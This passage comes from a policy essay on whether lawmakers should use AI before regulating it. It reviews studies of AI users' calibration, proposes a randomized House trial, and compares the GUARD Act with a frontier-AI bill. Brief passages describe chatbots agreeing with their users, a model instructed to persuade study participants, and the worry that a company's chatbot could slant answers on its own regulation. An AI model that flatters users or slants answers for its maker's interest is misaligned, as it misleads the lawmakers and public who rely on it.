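If senators reacted to ChatGPT as the British participants did, 67 of the 100 would support limits without doing the tasks and 58 would after doing them. Most bills need 60 votes, so the difference could matter. But senators don't vote on statements as vague as the one in the survey, and there are several reasons to doubt that they would react the same way.

No one seems to have published an experiment in which officials were randomly assigned to use AI and then asked about regulating it. The closest evidence is from surveys of local American officials that Hatz and colleagues ran before and after ChatGPT came out. Support for regulation rose by 18 points between the surveys, while views on specific policies such as a robot tax or a universal basic income didn't change significantly. Nobody controlled which officials used ChatGPT, so the surveys are weak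 evidence about the effect of using it. But the rise was about twice as large as the drop in the British experiment, so larger changes in opinion could easily hide the effect of half an hour with a chatbot.

The British participants were also unusual. When YouGov looked for them in the spring of 2023, only about one in six of the people it asked had a ChatGPT account. Two-thirds of the final sample were men and nearly 80% had a degree, much like a legislature, but they were younger, with an average age of 40. The researchers found no significant difference between people over 45 and younger ones in how ChatGPT affected their views of AI, but they suspect that the older people with accounts were especially keen on technology. A firm non-user like Senator Wicker probably wouldn't have been in the sample.

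Politicians also have parties and voters to consider. In 2023 few people in Britain or America thought of AI as a partisan issue, and people change their minds more easily on questions where their side hasn't taken a position. By the end of 2026 members of Congress had been arguing about AI for months, and many had campaigned on it. A senator who has promised voters a moratorium is unlikely to drop it because she finds a chatbot useful.

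The technology has changed even more than the politics. ChatGPT in July 2023 was only a chatbot, whereas a lawmaker who tries frontier AI now may give an agent a job that would take an assistant all day. If the British participants relaxed because the AI was useful, a better system might relax the lawmaker further. But they also wrote more than the comparison group about what AI couldn't do, and if part of their relief came from seeing its limits, a much more capable system could have the opposite effect. In the University of St.Gallen summary, the researchers similarly warn that people may worry more about their own jobs as AI improves and companies use it more widely.

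Newer experiments haven't yet answered this. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, by Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, describes a study of 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany that compares expert forecasts with personal encounters with AI. It should give a much better idea of which matters more, but the participants watch a video that simulates working or competing with AI instead of using it themselves.

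*DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closer to real use. Participants discuss policy proposals with a chatbot, and six of the twelve topics are about how chatbots should deal with people. The researchers thought that talking to a chatbot about any subject might teach people something about AI and shift their views, so they included a control condition to account for this. An experiment on lawmakers would need the same precaution. Otherwise, if a senator changed her mind about an AI bill after discussing it with Claude, nobody could tell whether she had learned from seeing Claude work or been persuaded by its arguments.

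We also don't know how long the effect of using AI lasts. The British participants answered the questions within minutes of finishing the tasks, and nobody asked them again the following week. A bill can take two years to pass, and in that time a lawmaker who tried a chatbot for half an hour may forget the experience or start using one every day.

Even a large and lasting effect on people's views would not show that their judgement had improved. The British researchers asked whether the government should limit "some forms" of AI, so someone could say yes because of facial recognition and have no objection to frontier models. Barisione, Rama and Marolla (2025), in *Between AI fear and digital agency*, raise the possibility that inexperienced users overestimate the risks of generative AI while experienced ones are overconfident. If so, using AI could correct people's exaggerated fears but make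 them overconfident.

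## Does using AI make people more accurate about what it can do?

Barisione and colleagues suspect that experienced users are overconfident. Since 2024, several researchers have tested this by comparing what people believe about AI with what it does. They found that people can use AI for many hours and still misjudge how much it helps them, though a short reminder at the right moment can make them better at catching its mistakes.

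Using AI might make people more accurate about what it can do now, when it fails, or what it will be able to do next. A lawyer who uses a chatbot every day might know that it drafts good letters, but fail to notice that it has invented a court case and have no idea whether it could handle a whole lawsuit in two years.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In the first half of 2025, METR compared software developers' beliefs about how AI affected their productivity with its measured effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers did 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or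 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

Before each coin flip, the developers predicted how long the task would take with and without AI. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
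| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers were slower with AI, but after months of taking part they still believed it had made them faster. They misjudged AI's effect even though they were quite good at judging the tasks themselves. Their predictions of how long each task would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match.

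A likely reason is that each developer did each task only once. Someone who fixes a bug in two hours with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work can easily seem quicker than it is.

The slowdown may not apply to many other people. The study had only 16 developers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Their projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew things about the projects that the AI didn't. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that 96 engineers in a trial at Google did a complex task about 21% faster with AI, although that estimate was also imprecise. But even if AI doesn't slow people down in general, the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured shows that skilled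 people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down work they do every day.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, which could also easily be due to chance. The 18% is close to the time saving that the original developers had wrongly believed they were getting a few months earlier. If the estimate is right, their belief became accurate because the tools had improved.

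METR doesn't trust these newer figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

Later estimates are higher but rest on weaker evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic. He started from the company's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24, and assumed that the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR (2026) has also surveyed people about how much AI helps them, but warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

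The same difficulty applies to what people in Congress say about AI. Sydney Broome, the House press secretary who said that Claude saves her three or four hours a week, may well be right, but she can't be sure unless she sometimes does the same kind of work without it and times herself.

### Overrating work done with ChatGPT

People also tend to overestimate how well they have done with AI's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the law school entrance test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. On average, participants got 13.0 right, about three more than people in an earlier study who had no AI, but they thought they had got 16.5 right. Even the best 22 participants, who each got 16 right, guessed 17.7 on average.

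The participants also expected ChatGPT to solve about 16.5 of the problems by itself. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most people rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and often just copied the question in and accepted the answer. So when they overrated themselves, they were probably largely overrating ChatGPT.

Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. Expertise may make people complacent, but participants rated their own knowledge, and people who are generally sure of themselves will rate themselves highly at both understanding AI and solving logic problems. The comparison with people who had no AI is also weak, because Fernandes and colleagues took that group from a different study instead of assigning participants to it. The published version of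 the research added a second experiment and offered participants extra money for judging their scores accurately, but they still overestimated their scores.

A larger experiment did not find this overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would get right in a final test. People in all five groups did slightly better than they had predicted, by 0.9 questions in the group without AI and by 0.5 in the group that used AI with no extra help. The differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

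The researchers also checked whether people were more confident when they were right. When comparing a correct and a wrong answer from the same person, the correct one had the higher confidence rating about 75% of the time in the group without AI, compared with 70% in the group that only used AI. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the figure would be 50%. The gap between the groups was again small enough to be due to chance.

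Using AI doesn't necessarily make people overconfident. The risk may be greatest when they judge an answer a chatbot has just given them in fluent prose, as an aide would normally do when using one to check a fact for a member.

### Heavy users don't necessarily know more

If using AI taught people much about it, we would expect people who use it more to know more. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) polled four groups for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, and about two-thirds or more of each group expected people who know more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

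Seven studies by the same researchers found the opposite. The studies measured "AI literacy", meaning factual knowledge about AI, six of them with multiple-choice tests. In one, a representative US sample of 1,006 people took a 25-question test and said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as designing a business plan. Each extra correct answer went with a shift of 0.10 points towards the human on a seven-point scale, so ten more correct answers went with a shift of about one point.

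In another study, of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI thought it was less capable of things like driving a car or composing a song, and they were more afraid of what it might do to humanity. So they weren't keener to use AI because they thought it was more capable. Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that the resulting awe makes them want to use it. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as emotion or humour, people who knew more were keener.

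Most of these studies measured whether people wanted to use AI. One instead asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tools in the past six months, and again those who knew less about AI used them more. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data and found that this pattern came mainly from less common tools, such as image generators and meditation apps. For these tools, the odds that a person had tried one were about a third lower for each standard deviation increase in their AI knowledge score. The link was much weaker for writing assistants such as ChatGPT. It was statistically significant after adjusting for the same characteristics as Tully and colleagues, but not after adjusting for age and income and leaving out people's general readiness to adopt technology.

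Lawmakers are more likely to try chatbots than other AI tools, so the evidence on chatbots is the most relevant here. The fairest reading of it is that frequent users know no more about AI than other people, and perhaps slightly less. They may still have learned a good deal. If people who know little about AI are the quickest to start using it, what they learn might only bring them level with everyone else.

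How much people think they know about AI can also affect their politics differently from how much they actually know. In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans, who tended to think they could use ChatGPT more critically, ethically and efficiently than others. The size of this gap was related to how much people felt they knew about ChatGPT, but not to how much they knew when tested. People with a larger gap were less likely to support government regulation of ChatGPT.

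The survey can't show causation. But if feeling knowledgeable widens the gap, a legislator who becomes comfortable with ChatGPT could start to oppose regulation without learning anything new about the risks. She might be right that she can handle ChatGPT herself, but the rules would also apply to everyone else.

### Learning when to distrust a model

The best evidence that people can learn to catch AI's mistakes comes from an experiment at a Chinese university. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) randomly assigned 342 undergraduates to answer reasoning questions alone, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT followed by a short prompt to reflect before giving a final answer. When ChatGPT's advice was wrong, students accepted it 62.4% of the time without the reflection prompt and 39.7% of the time with it.

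The prompt made students better at telling good advice from bad and at recognising how much ChatGPT had influenced them, rather than just making them reject everything it told them. ChatGPT was about equally accurate in both groups, so the difference wasn't due to better advice.

Even with the prompt, the students accepted two in five wrong recommendations. They also saw the prompt every time, just before they answered. A lawmaker who uses ChatGPT at home gets no such reminder, and Ren didn't test whether students remained more careful after the prompts stopped. His experiment covered academic questions at one university, and its results may not apply to an aide hurriedly checking a claim about an AI bill.

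In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tried something similar during people's everyday chatbot use. They recruited 45 Americans who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. In the first week, a browser extension silently checked the chatbots' answers with a second AI model. In the second week, it showed people its warnings, for instance that an answer might be invented or that the chatbot was flattering them. It flagged about 44% of answers, mostly for minor problems.

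Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of AI's potential harms. One wrote that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". The participants already used AI for at least an hour a day, so if they had been underestimating its errors, ordinary use hadn't corrected that.

There was no comparison group, however, and participants' use of the chatbots didn't clearly change. The warnings could also be wrong. In a check of 100 conversations, the second model agreed with a human about whether there was any problem 75% of the time, slightly more often than another human did (71%). Even so, false alarms may have made some participants more suspicious.

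Both studies prompted people to look for mistakes, which everyday use usually doesn't do. Ordinary users often don't find out that an answer was wrong, especially if they asked because they didn't know the answer. Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out the next day whether it rained.

Researchers have rarely measured this kind of accuracy, even in education, where AI use is common. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, a research review, found 56 relevant studies since ChatGPT came out. Only one compared learners' judgements of their own performance with how they actually did, and it used an AI diagnostic feedback system, not a chatbot.

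### Forecasts

No study seems to have tested whether using AI makes people better at predicting how it will improve. METR's trial offers a small clue. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, while experts who were not doing the work predicted 38% or 39%. AI actually slowed the work down, so both groups were wrong, but the developers were closer. That may be because they knew the projects' code better, rather than because they knew more about AI.

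The experts in METR's trial were too optimistic about AI, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were too pessimistic about its performance on benchmarks. Expert opinion therefore doesn't err in one consistent direction that lawmakers could correct for. People outside the work may overestimate how useful today's AI is and underestimate how fast it improves.

Someone who tries today's AI learns what it can do now, but not how fast it is improving. To see that, she would need to give the same task to an older model too, or repeat it in six months. A developer who concluded from METR's first results that AI would slow him down would have been right in the spring of 2025 and quite possibly wrong by the end of the year.

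### What everyday use leaves out

The AI that most people use every day is a poor sample of what frontier AI can do, so a lawmaker could pay close attention to every answer it gives and still be misled.

Free accounts often provide smaller or older models than paid ones. If time horizons double every four to seven months, a model a year behind the frontier can handle tasks only between an eighth and a third as long as the best models can. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2024, found it useless and never went back has an even more outdated impression of what AI can do.

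People also tend to give AI simple tasks. An aide who asks for a summary of a two-page letter will get much the same result from a mediocre model and an excellent one. The differences show up in long, difficult jobs, where the user has to provide files and tools and let an agent work for hours. For this reason, testers put a lot of effort into getting the best performance out of a model, while the participants in Fernandes and colleagues' research mostly typed one prompt. Checking the result of a long job may also take expertise that the user doesn't have.

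Safeguards hide some of the abilities that matter most for regulation. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model behind it could break into a power company's network. She asks the public version to try, and it refuses. If OpenAI's safeguards block such requests 99% of the time whether or not the model could carry them out, the refusal should leave her estimate at 30%.

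A result is evidence for one possibility over another only if it is more likely when that possibility is true. If a model without safeguards tried a task and failed, that would be some evidence that it was weak, because a capable model would fail less often. She can't even learn much about OpenAI's safeguards from Astra's refusal, since it shows only that they blocked one request from one person who wasn't trying very hard to get round them.

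The senator could easily make the opposite mistake. If Astra helps her with a simple security question, she might conclude that it would help a criminal with a difficult one. She would need to see results from tests without the safeguards, which show what the model can do, and from serious attempts to break the safeguards, which show how well they work.

Policymakers can't try some models at all, because companies reserve them for their own staff or, as with Claude Mythos, for selected customers. However much policymakers use the public products, they may never see what the restricted models can do.

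This bias can run in either direction. Safeguards, old models and short prompts make AI look weaker than it is, while easy tasks and unchecked wrong answers can make it look stronger. A lawmaker can't correct for the bias just by using the same chatbot more often.

### A trial in the House of Representatives

None of these studies tested officials, and none compared using AI with reading about it. The US House of Representatives would be a good place to do both, because its 435 voting members have separate offices that do broadly similar work. Researchers could randomly assign 218 offices to structured use of frontier AI and 217 to written briefings. They should assign whole offices rather than individual aides, since aides who share a room will tell one another what they have learned.

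Structured use might consist of four two-hour sessions with the best models on general sale. Staff would get tasks with known answers, predict whether the model would succeed, and find out immediately if they were right. They would also give an agent a long job, and repeat some tasks on a model from a year earlier to see how quickly models are changing. The other group would spend the same eight hours reading about the same models, including their test scores and failures. If that group did nothing instead, any difference between the groups might come only from spending eight hours learning about AI.

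The researchers shouldn't ask anyone to stop using AI. Many House staff already use it, and METR's follow-up study had problems because people didn't want to give it up. The trial would therefore compare what structured use and briefings each add to people's normal AI use.

A month later, staff in both groups would take the same tests:

- factual questions about current AI, with a dated answer key
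- twenty answers from an AI model, half of them containing an error, where staff give the probability that each is correct
- probabilities for several dozen events over the next year, which the researchers would later mark with Brier's score

The smallest effect such a trial could detect depends on how much the two groups' average scores would differ by chance if both kinds of training worked equally well. The typical size of that chance difference is called the standard error. If we measure scores in standard deviations, the average of a group of *n* offices has a variance of 1/*n*. Each group has half of the 435 offices, so its average has a variance of 2/435. The variance of the difference between the two averages is the sum of their variances, 4/435, and the standard error is the square root of that, about 0.096 standard deviations.

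By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if the true effect were exactly that large, bad luck would push the result below the line half the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, which researchers call 80% power, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That makes 2.8 in total, and

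2.8 × √(4/435) ≈ 0.27 standard deviations.

If the offices' average scores on a 100-point test had a standard deviation of 15 points, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points. That difference would put the average office in the structured-use group ahead of about 61% of the offices that got briefings.

The effect of Ren's reflection prompt was about half a standard deviation, based on a common conversion from odds. The House trial could detect an effect about half that size. It would need this sensitivity because training that ended a month earlier will probably have less effect than a reminder shown just before someone answers.

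The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect would rise from 0.27 to 0.38 if only half the offices agreed to take part. If all of them took part but a fifth of those in the structured-use group never attended the sessions, the effect on the rest would have to be about 0.34 for the trial to detect it reliably. Testing everyone before the training as well would make it possible to adjust for earlier scores. If offices' scores before and after had a correlation of 0.6, this adjustment would lower the smallest detectable effect to about 0.21.

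The forecasts need more care than the other tests. All the offices would be predicting the same events, so adding more offices wouldn't cancel out luck in how those events turned out. If structured use simply made people expect faster progress, they would score better in a fast year and worse in a slow one. The researchers would need to ask about many different kinds of events, including some that fast progress would make less likely, and repeat the forecasts for more than one year.

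## Should lawmakers use the systems they regulate?

No legislature seems to have run a trial like that, so lawmakers have to decide without one whether to use AI before they write rules for it. Debate about this often fails to separate trying an AI system to find out what it is like, which brings most of the benefits, from relying on it to do legislative work, which brings most of the risks.

### The case for use

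Senator Jim Banks of Indiana told Otterbein and colleagues that experience with AI helps when legislating on it. An unnamed House Democrat went further, saying that anyone who oversees AI "has to be someone who's a regular user". Senator Hickenlooper, who was astonished that any of his colleagues don't use AI, seems to agree. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist who co-founded a group that presses his party to act faster on AI, gave as the reason that policymakers have to understand what AI can do before they can work out what to do about it.

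Flaherty's reason shows that lawmakers need knowledge, but they need to use AI only if using it teaches them something reading wouldn't. It plausibly does. A senator who formed her idea of chatbots in 2023 may still imagine a program that writes clumsy poems and invents its sources. If she asks a current agent to collect every state's chatbot rules into one table, she can see within the hour that her idea is out of date. An article could tell her the same thing, but she might dismiss it as advertising.

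A lawmaker who uses these systems will also see them fail, especially if she asks about something she knows well. A former prosecutor will notice when a chatbot misstates a rule of evidence, an error most other people would miss.

Using a chatbot can also help a lawmaker question the company that makes it. Suppose an executive tells a hearing that his chatbot always sends suicidal users to a crisis line. If she tried several phrasings the night before and it did so for only some of them, she can ask him to explain the difference. He may have a good explanation.

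An anonymous Republican senator told Axios that low use of AI had helped produce a "knee-jerk negative reaction" to it among several colleagues. That fits the British experiment in which ChatGPT users became less keen on limits. But the senator's colleagues could also be reacting to polls that show voters turning against AI, and their reaction isn't necessarily mistaken.

### The case against

Representative Pallone took the opposite view in a statement after Axios interviewed him. He said people don't need to do drugs like heroin to know that governments should regulate them, and that members of Congress don't need to spend all day talking to chatbots to know they should rein in AI.

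Lawmakers can learn some things about a product without using it. We know from hospitals and coroners that heroin is deadly, and someone who tried it once and enjoyed it would have worse evidence of its danger than someone who had only read the statistics. The same may be true of chatbots that act as friends or partners, since a lonely person could enjoy one that is bad for them.

The comparison with heroin is weaker in other ways. Heroin is the same chemical that Bayer began selling in 1898, so an old book about its effects is still mostly right, whereas a two-year-old book about AI isn't. Trying heroin is dangerous, but most adults can try a chatbot for an afternoon at almost no risk. Congress also banned heroin outright. Most AI bills try to keep the product and remove some of its harms, and lawmakers need to know more to decide how to do that than to decide that AI needs regulating.

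Senator Kaine said he has read a lot about AI and trusts his own judgement more than he trusts AI. His trust in his own judgement is no objection to Banks and Flaherty, since neither wants a chatbot to decide how he votes. His point about reading is better, because in a week he can read about thousands of other people's experiences, including harmful ones he would never have himself, and about models he can't access.

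Kaine does have a little experience of AI. He told Axios that he had seen a tool try to summarise email chains and that "they often get it wrong". His caution is reasonable, but an email summariser is a poor guide to what a frontier agent can do.

### How other regulators learn

The doctors and statisticians who review medicines at the US Food and Drug Administration don't take the medicines themselves. Companies run randomized trials, and the agency's staff check the data and inspect the factories. They would learn very little from one person's experience, because patients often recover without treatment and any one patient is unlikely to have a rare side effect.

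Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 1,000. A lawmaker who has had 200 conversations with it has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of never having seen such an answer. It would take about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Personal use matters more in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration employs test pilots, who fly new types of aircraft before the agency certifies them. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the agency's head, Steve Dickson, a former airline pilot, flew the plane himself in September 2020 before he let it return to service. But his flight came at the end of a long engineering review and probably did more to reassure passengers than to find faults.

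The MAX also shows how little regular users can know about a system. Airline pilots had flown it for more than a year before the first crash, and most didn't know about the software that would push the nose down when a sensor failed. Boeing had left that software out of the pilots' manuals, and it stayed inactive on normal flights. Someone would have had to study Boeing's engineering records to find the problem in time.

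The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every working power plant, where they read the logs and watch the operators. It also trains staff on simulated control rooms, but its inspectors don't run the reactors.

So regulators benefit from using what they regulate when a trained person can feel or see what is wrong, and much less when a harm is rare or hidden. AI has both kinds of fault. In all three industries, the people with technical experience work for an agency. Nobody expects the senators who oversee aviation to have pilot's licences, which supports Pallone's view.

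But Congress can leave the details of drug and aircraft safety to agencies with decades of experience and the power to refuse approval. No federal agency has a comparable power over frontier models, so the people who write the first AI bills have to make more of the technical judgements themselves.

### Two bills compared

How much using AI would help a lawmaker depends on the bill. The GUARD Act deals with chatbots that children can talk to, while the draft Great American AI Act deals mainly with the most powerful models.

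Senator Hawley, who has said that neither he nor his staff use AI, introduced the GUARD Act with Senator Blumenthal in October 2025. Kaine and Whitehouse, who don't seek out AI, are among the cosponsors. The bill's first version required an account and an age check for almost every general chatbot, and required chatbots to remind users every 30 minutes that they were talking to a machine.

The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill and approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The U.S. Senate's revised *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) requires age checks only for "AI companions" and bars minors from using them. It also makes it a crime, with a fine of up to $250,000 per offence, to offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring,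 that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to harm themselves. Every public chatbot must still disclose at the start of a conversation that it is an AI.

We can't tell whether the bill's first version was so broad because its sponsors didn't use AI. They may have wanted a broad rule, or room to negotiate. But someone who used a chatbot for spreadsheets at work might have noticed sooner that a bill about AI companions also covered office software.

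The full Senate doesn't seem to have voted on the bill before the elections. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reported that senators would do no legislative business until 9 November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, it lapses and a member has to reintroduce it.

The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's draft framework from June 2026, would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. These developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Licensed outside auditors would check their compliance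 every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of this draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Among other changes, the bill limits the duty to hire an outside verifier to "very large" developers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). It was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. One of the committees is Energy and Commerce, where Pallone is the senior Democrat. The majority party chairs House committees, so after the Democrats' win in November he would normally become chair in January.

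The table lists some factual questions that each proposal raises.

| Proposal | Question | What a lawmaker's own use can show | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Does a chatbot disclose at the start that it is an AI? | The answer, for each chatbot she opens | Checks of the less popular chatbots |
| GUARD Act | Would the definition of a companion cover a general assistant? | How the assistant replies when she confides in it | A lawyer's reading and conversations over several weeks |
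| GUARD Act | Do age checks work? | Whether one works for her | Error rates for thousands of adults and minors |
| GUARD Act | How often do chatbots push minors towards sexual talk or self-harm? | Very little | Company logs and tests from accounts set up as a child's |
| GUARD Act | Do companions harm teenagers overall? | Nothing | Studies that follow users and a comparison group |
| Great American AI Act | Does a product refuse what its developer says it refuses? | Its response to a few simple attempts | Thousands of attempts by skilled testers |
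| Great American AI Act | Could a model help someone cause a catastrophe? | Nothing reliable | Expert tests with the safeguards off |
| Great American AI Act | Does a developer follow its own safety framework? | Nothing | Internal records and interviews with staff |
| Great American AI Act | Has a model caused an incident inside the company? | Nothing | Logs, incident reports and whistleblowers |

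Using AI systems helps lawmakers most in assessing the GUARD Act's definition of an AI companion. The definition can cover a chatbot that simulates an emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A lawmaker could tell an ordinary assistant that she feels lonely. If it replies warmly and asks her to say more, the definition may cover more than its drafters intended. The digital rights group EFF, which opposes the bill, also thinks its reach is still partly unclear.

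State legislators could do something similar to find loopholes in chatbot bills. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the tech industry had heavily influenced many of these state bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt most of the popular chatbots. A legislator could open the apps that teenagers in her district use and check whether the bill's wording covers each one. This would take an afternoon and might be the most useful way for her to spend time with AI.

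A senator who tries a chatbot herself would learn much less about harm. NPR describes Juliana, a girl from Colorado who began talking to chatbots in 2023, when she was 13, and died by suicide that November. Her family found out what chatbots had said to her only when investigators analysed her phone. A senator typing test messages from an adult's account would be unlikely to see anything similar, particularly if the company treats accounts differently by age.

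Trying an age check can also mislead a lawmaker. If a check wrongly rejected 2% of adults, about 98 of the 100 senators would pass it and might conclude that it worked. At that rate, a service with ten million adult users would lock out 200,000 of them.

A lawmaker can answer almost none of the important questions about the Great American AI Act by using AI herself. Broadband Breakfast reports that the draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as a cyberattack. She can't learn whether a model poses that risk by using it for everyday tasks such as planning her week. Pallone's argument is much more convincing for this bill than for the GUARD Act.

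Some disagreements about these bills are about values rather than facts. Senator Ted Cruz voted for the GUARD Act in committee but has his own bill, which would let parents manage children's chatbot accounts. Using a chatbot wouldn't show lawmakers whether parents or Congress should decide what a 16-year-old may use.

### Errors in legislative work

A lawmaker who lets AI do her work takes risks that she doesn't face when she is only trying it out. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research body, tested six AI models over two years on about 1,000 bills to see if they could help clear its backlog of bill summaries. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that fewer than 3% of the results met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met*).

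This is a bad result, but the 97% of summaries that failed weren't necessarily wrong, since an accurate summary could fail for leaving out something relevant. We also don't know how many first drafts by human analysts would pass, which models the service used, or how well it prompted them. Over two years, the earliest models would have become badly out of date. Donfried was also asking for $1.6 million a year for better models and five technical staff. The service plans to test five well-known products next, including ChatGPT and Claude, and those results will be more useful if it publishes them separately for each model.

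In the same week as the hearing, an amendment summary that Representative Luna had submitted to the House Rules Committee turned out to contain the words "Claude responded". Luna said that "most staff" use AI. Apparently nobody had read the summary carefully enough to notice the words. They did no harm, and a summary isn't the legal text, but a wrong date or a missing exception would have been harder to spot.

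Kansas legislators have no official guidelines for using chatbots, according to Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*. Some use them to summarise a bill before a hearing or a vote. At a committee meeting about AI, Representative Sean Willcott said AI had helped write his remarks. He also worries that people don't understand its limits.

Altaf Uddin, the Kansas Legislature's chief information technology officer, doesn't think AI should draft bills or amendments yet, because adding or dropping a single "not" can change what a bill means. Even a model that got 999 of every 1,000 sentences right would make at least one mistake in about one in ten 100-sentence bills, assuming its errors were independent.

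Legislators and officials are already using AI to draft legislation and regulations. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue writes that Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution in 2023 that ChatGPT had written, and that the Trump administration reportedly plans to draft transport regulations with Google's Gemini. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told her that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and AI might do better than some of them. Senior staff and members then check the drafts. But Calo also fears that AI will make new laws resemble old ones, because developers train the models on existing law.

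Those checks don't always happen. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, worries that lobbyists could use AI to write amendments and give them to a committee chair without any of the legislature's lawyers reading them. She knew of no case of this happening.

### Persuasion and dependence

A chatbot can also change what a lawmaker thinks. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with a model instructed to change their minds. Participants who got no warning moved about eight points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. Some of that movement may not be persuasion, because the model usually argued against people's starting views, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time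 anyway.

The researchers warned other participants, chosen at random, that AI can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. The warning cut the movement by about half (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which way the model would argue didn't clearly help more than the general warning. The warnings seem to have made people more alert to persuasion without clearly reducing their overall trust in AI.

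The study hasn't yet been peer reviewed, and its participants were members of the public. A senator with a settled position on AI might be harder to persuade. The model was also told to persuade participants, an instruction that an aide's chatbot normally doesn't have. But a chatbot can mislead a lawmaker without that instruction. Priestley points out that legislators often look for support for a bill they already want to pass, and chatbots tend to agree with their users.

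The worry is greater when the subject is AI itself, because the company that makes the chatbot has an interest in the answer. Priestley told McQue she was surprised that when she asks a model about the risks of AI, it gives her evidence that AI is risky. That is mildly reassuring, but a model could answer accurately about AI's risks in general and still be slanted on a narrow question, such as how much access auditors should have, which she would find much harder to detect. McQue gives no example of a company slanting its model this way. A lawmaker could ask rival companies' models the same question, though this wouldn't help if all the companies opposed the same rule.

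Congress could also come to depend on companies it regulates, even if their models' answers are always fair. Once an office has organised its work around Claude or ChatGPT, its staff may hesitate to support a rule that could make the product worse or more expensive. The planned use of Gemini for transport rules would raise a similar problem, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The arrangement could look bad to Waymo's competitors even if Gemini didn't favour Waymo.

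Staff may also give away information. An aide who pastes a confidential draft of an AI bill into a personal account could be sending it to a company the bill would regulate. The Congressional Research Service wants part of its $1.6 million for a system that can handle confidential material.

### Time saved and caution learned

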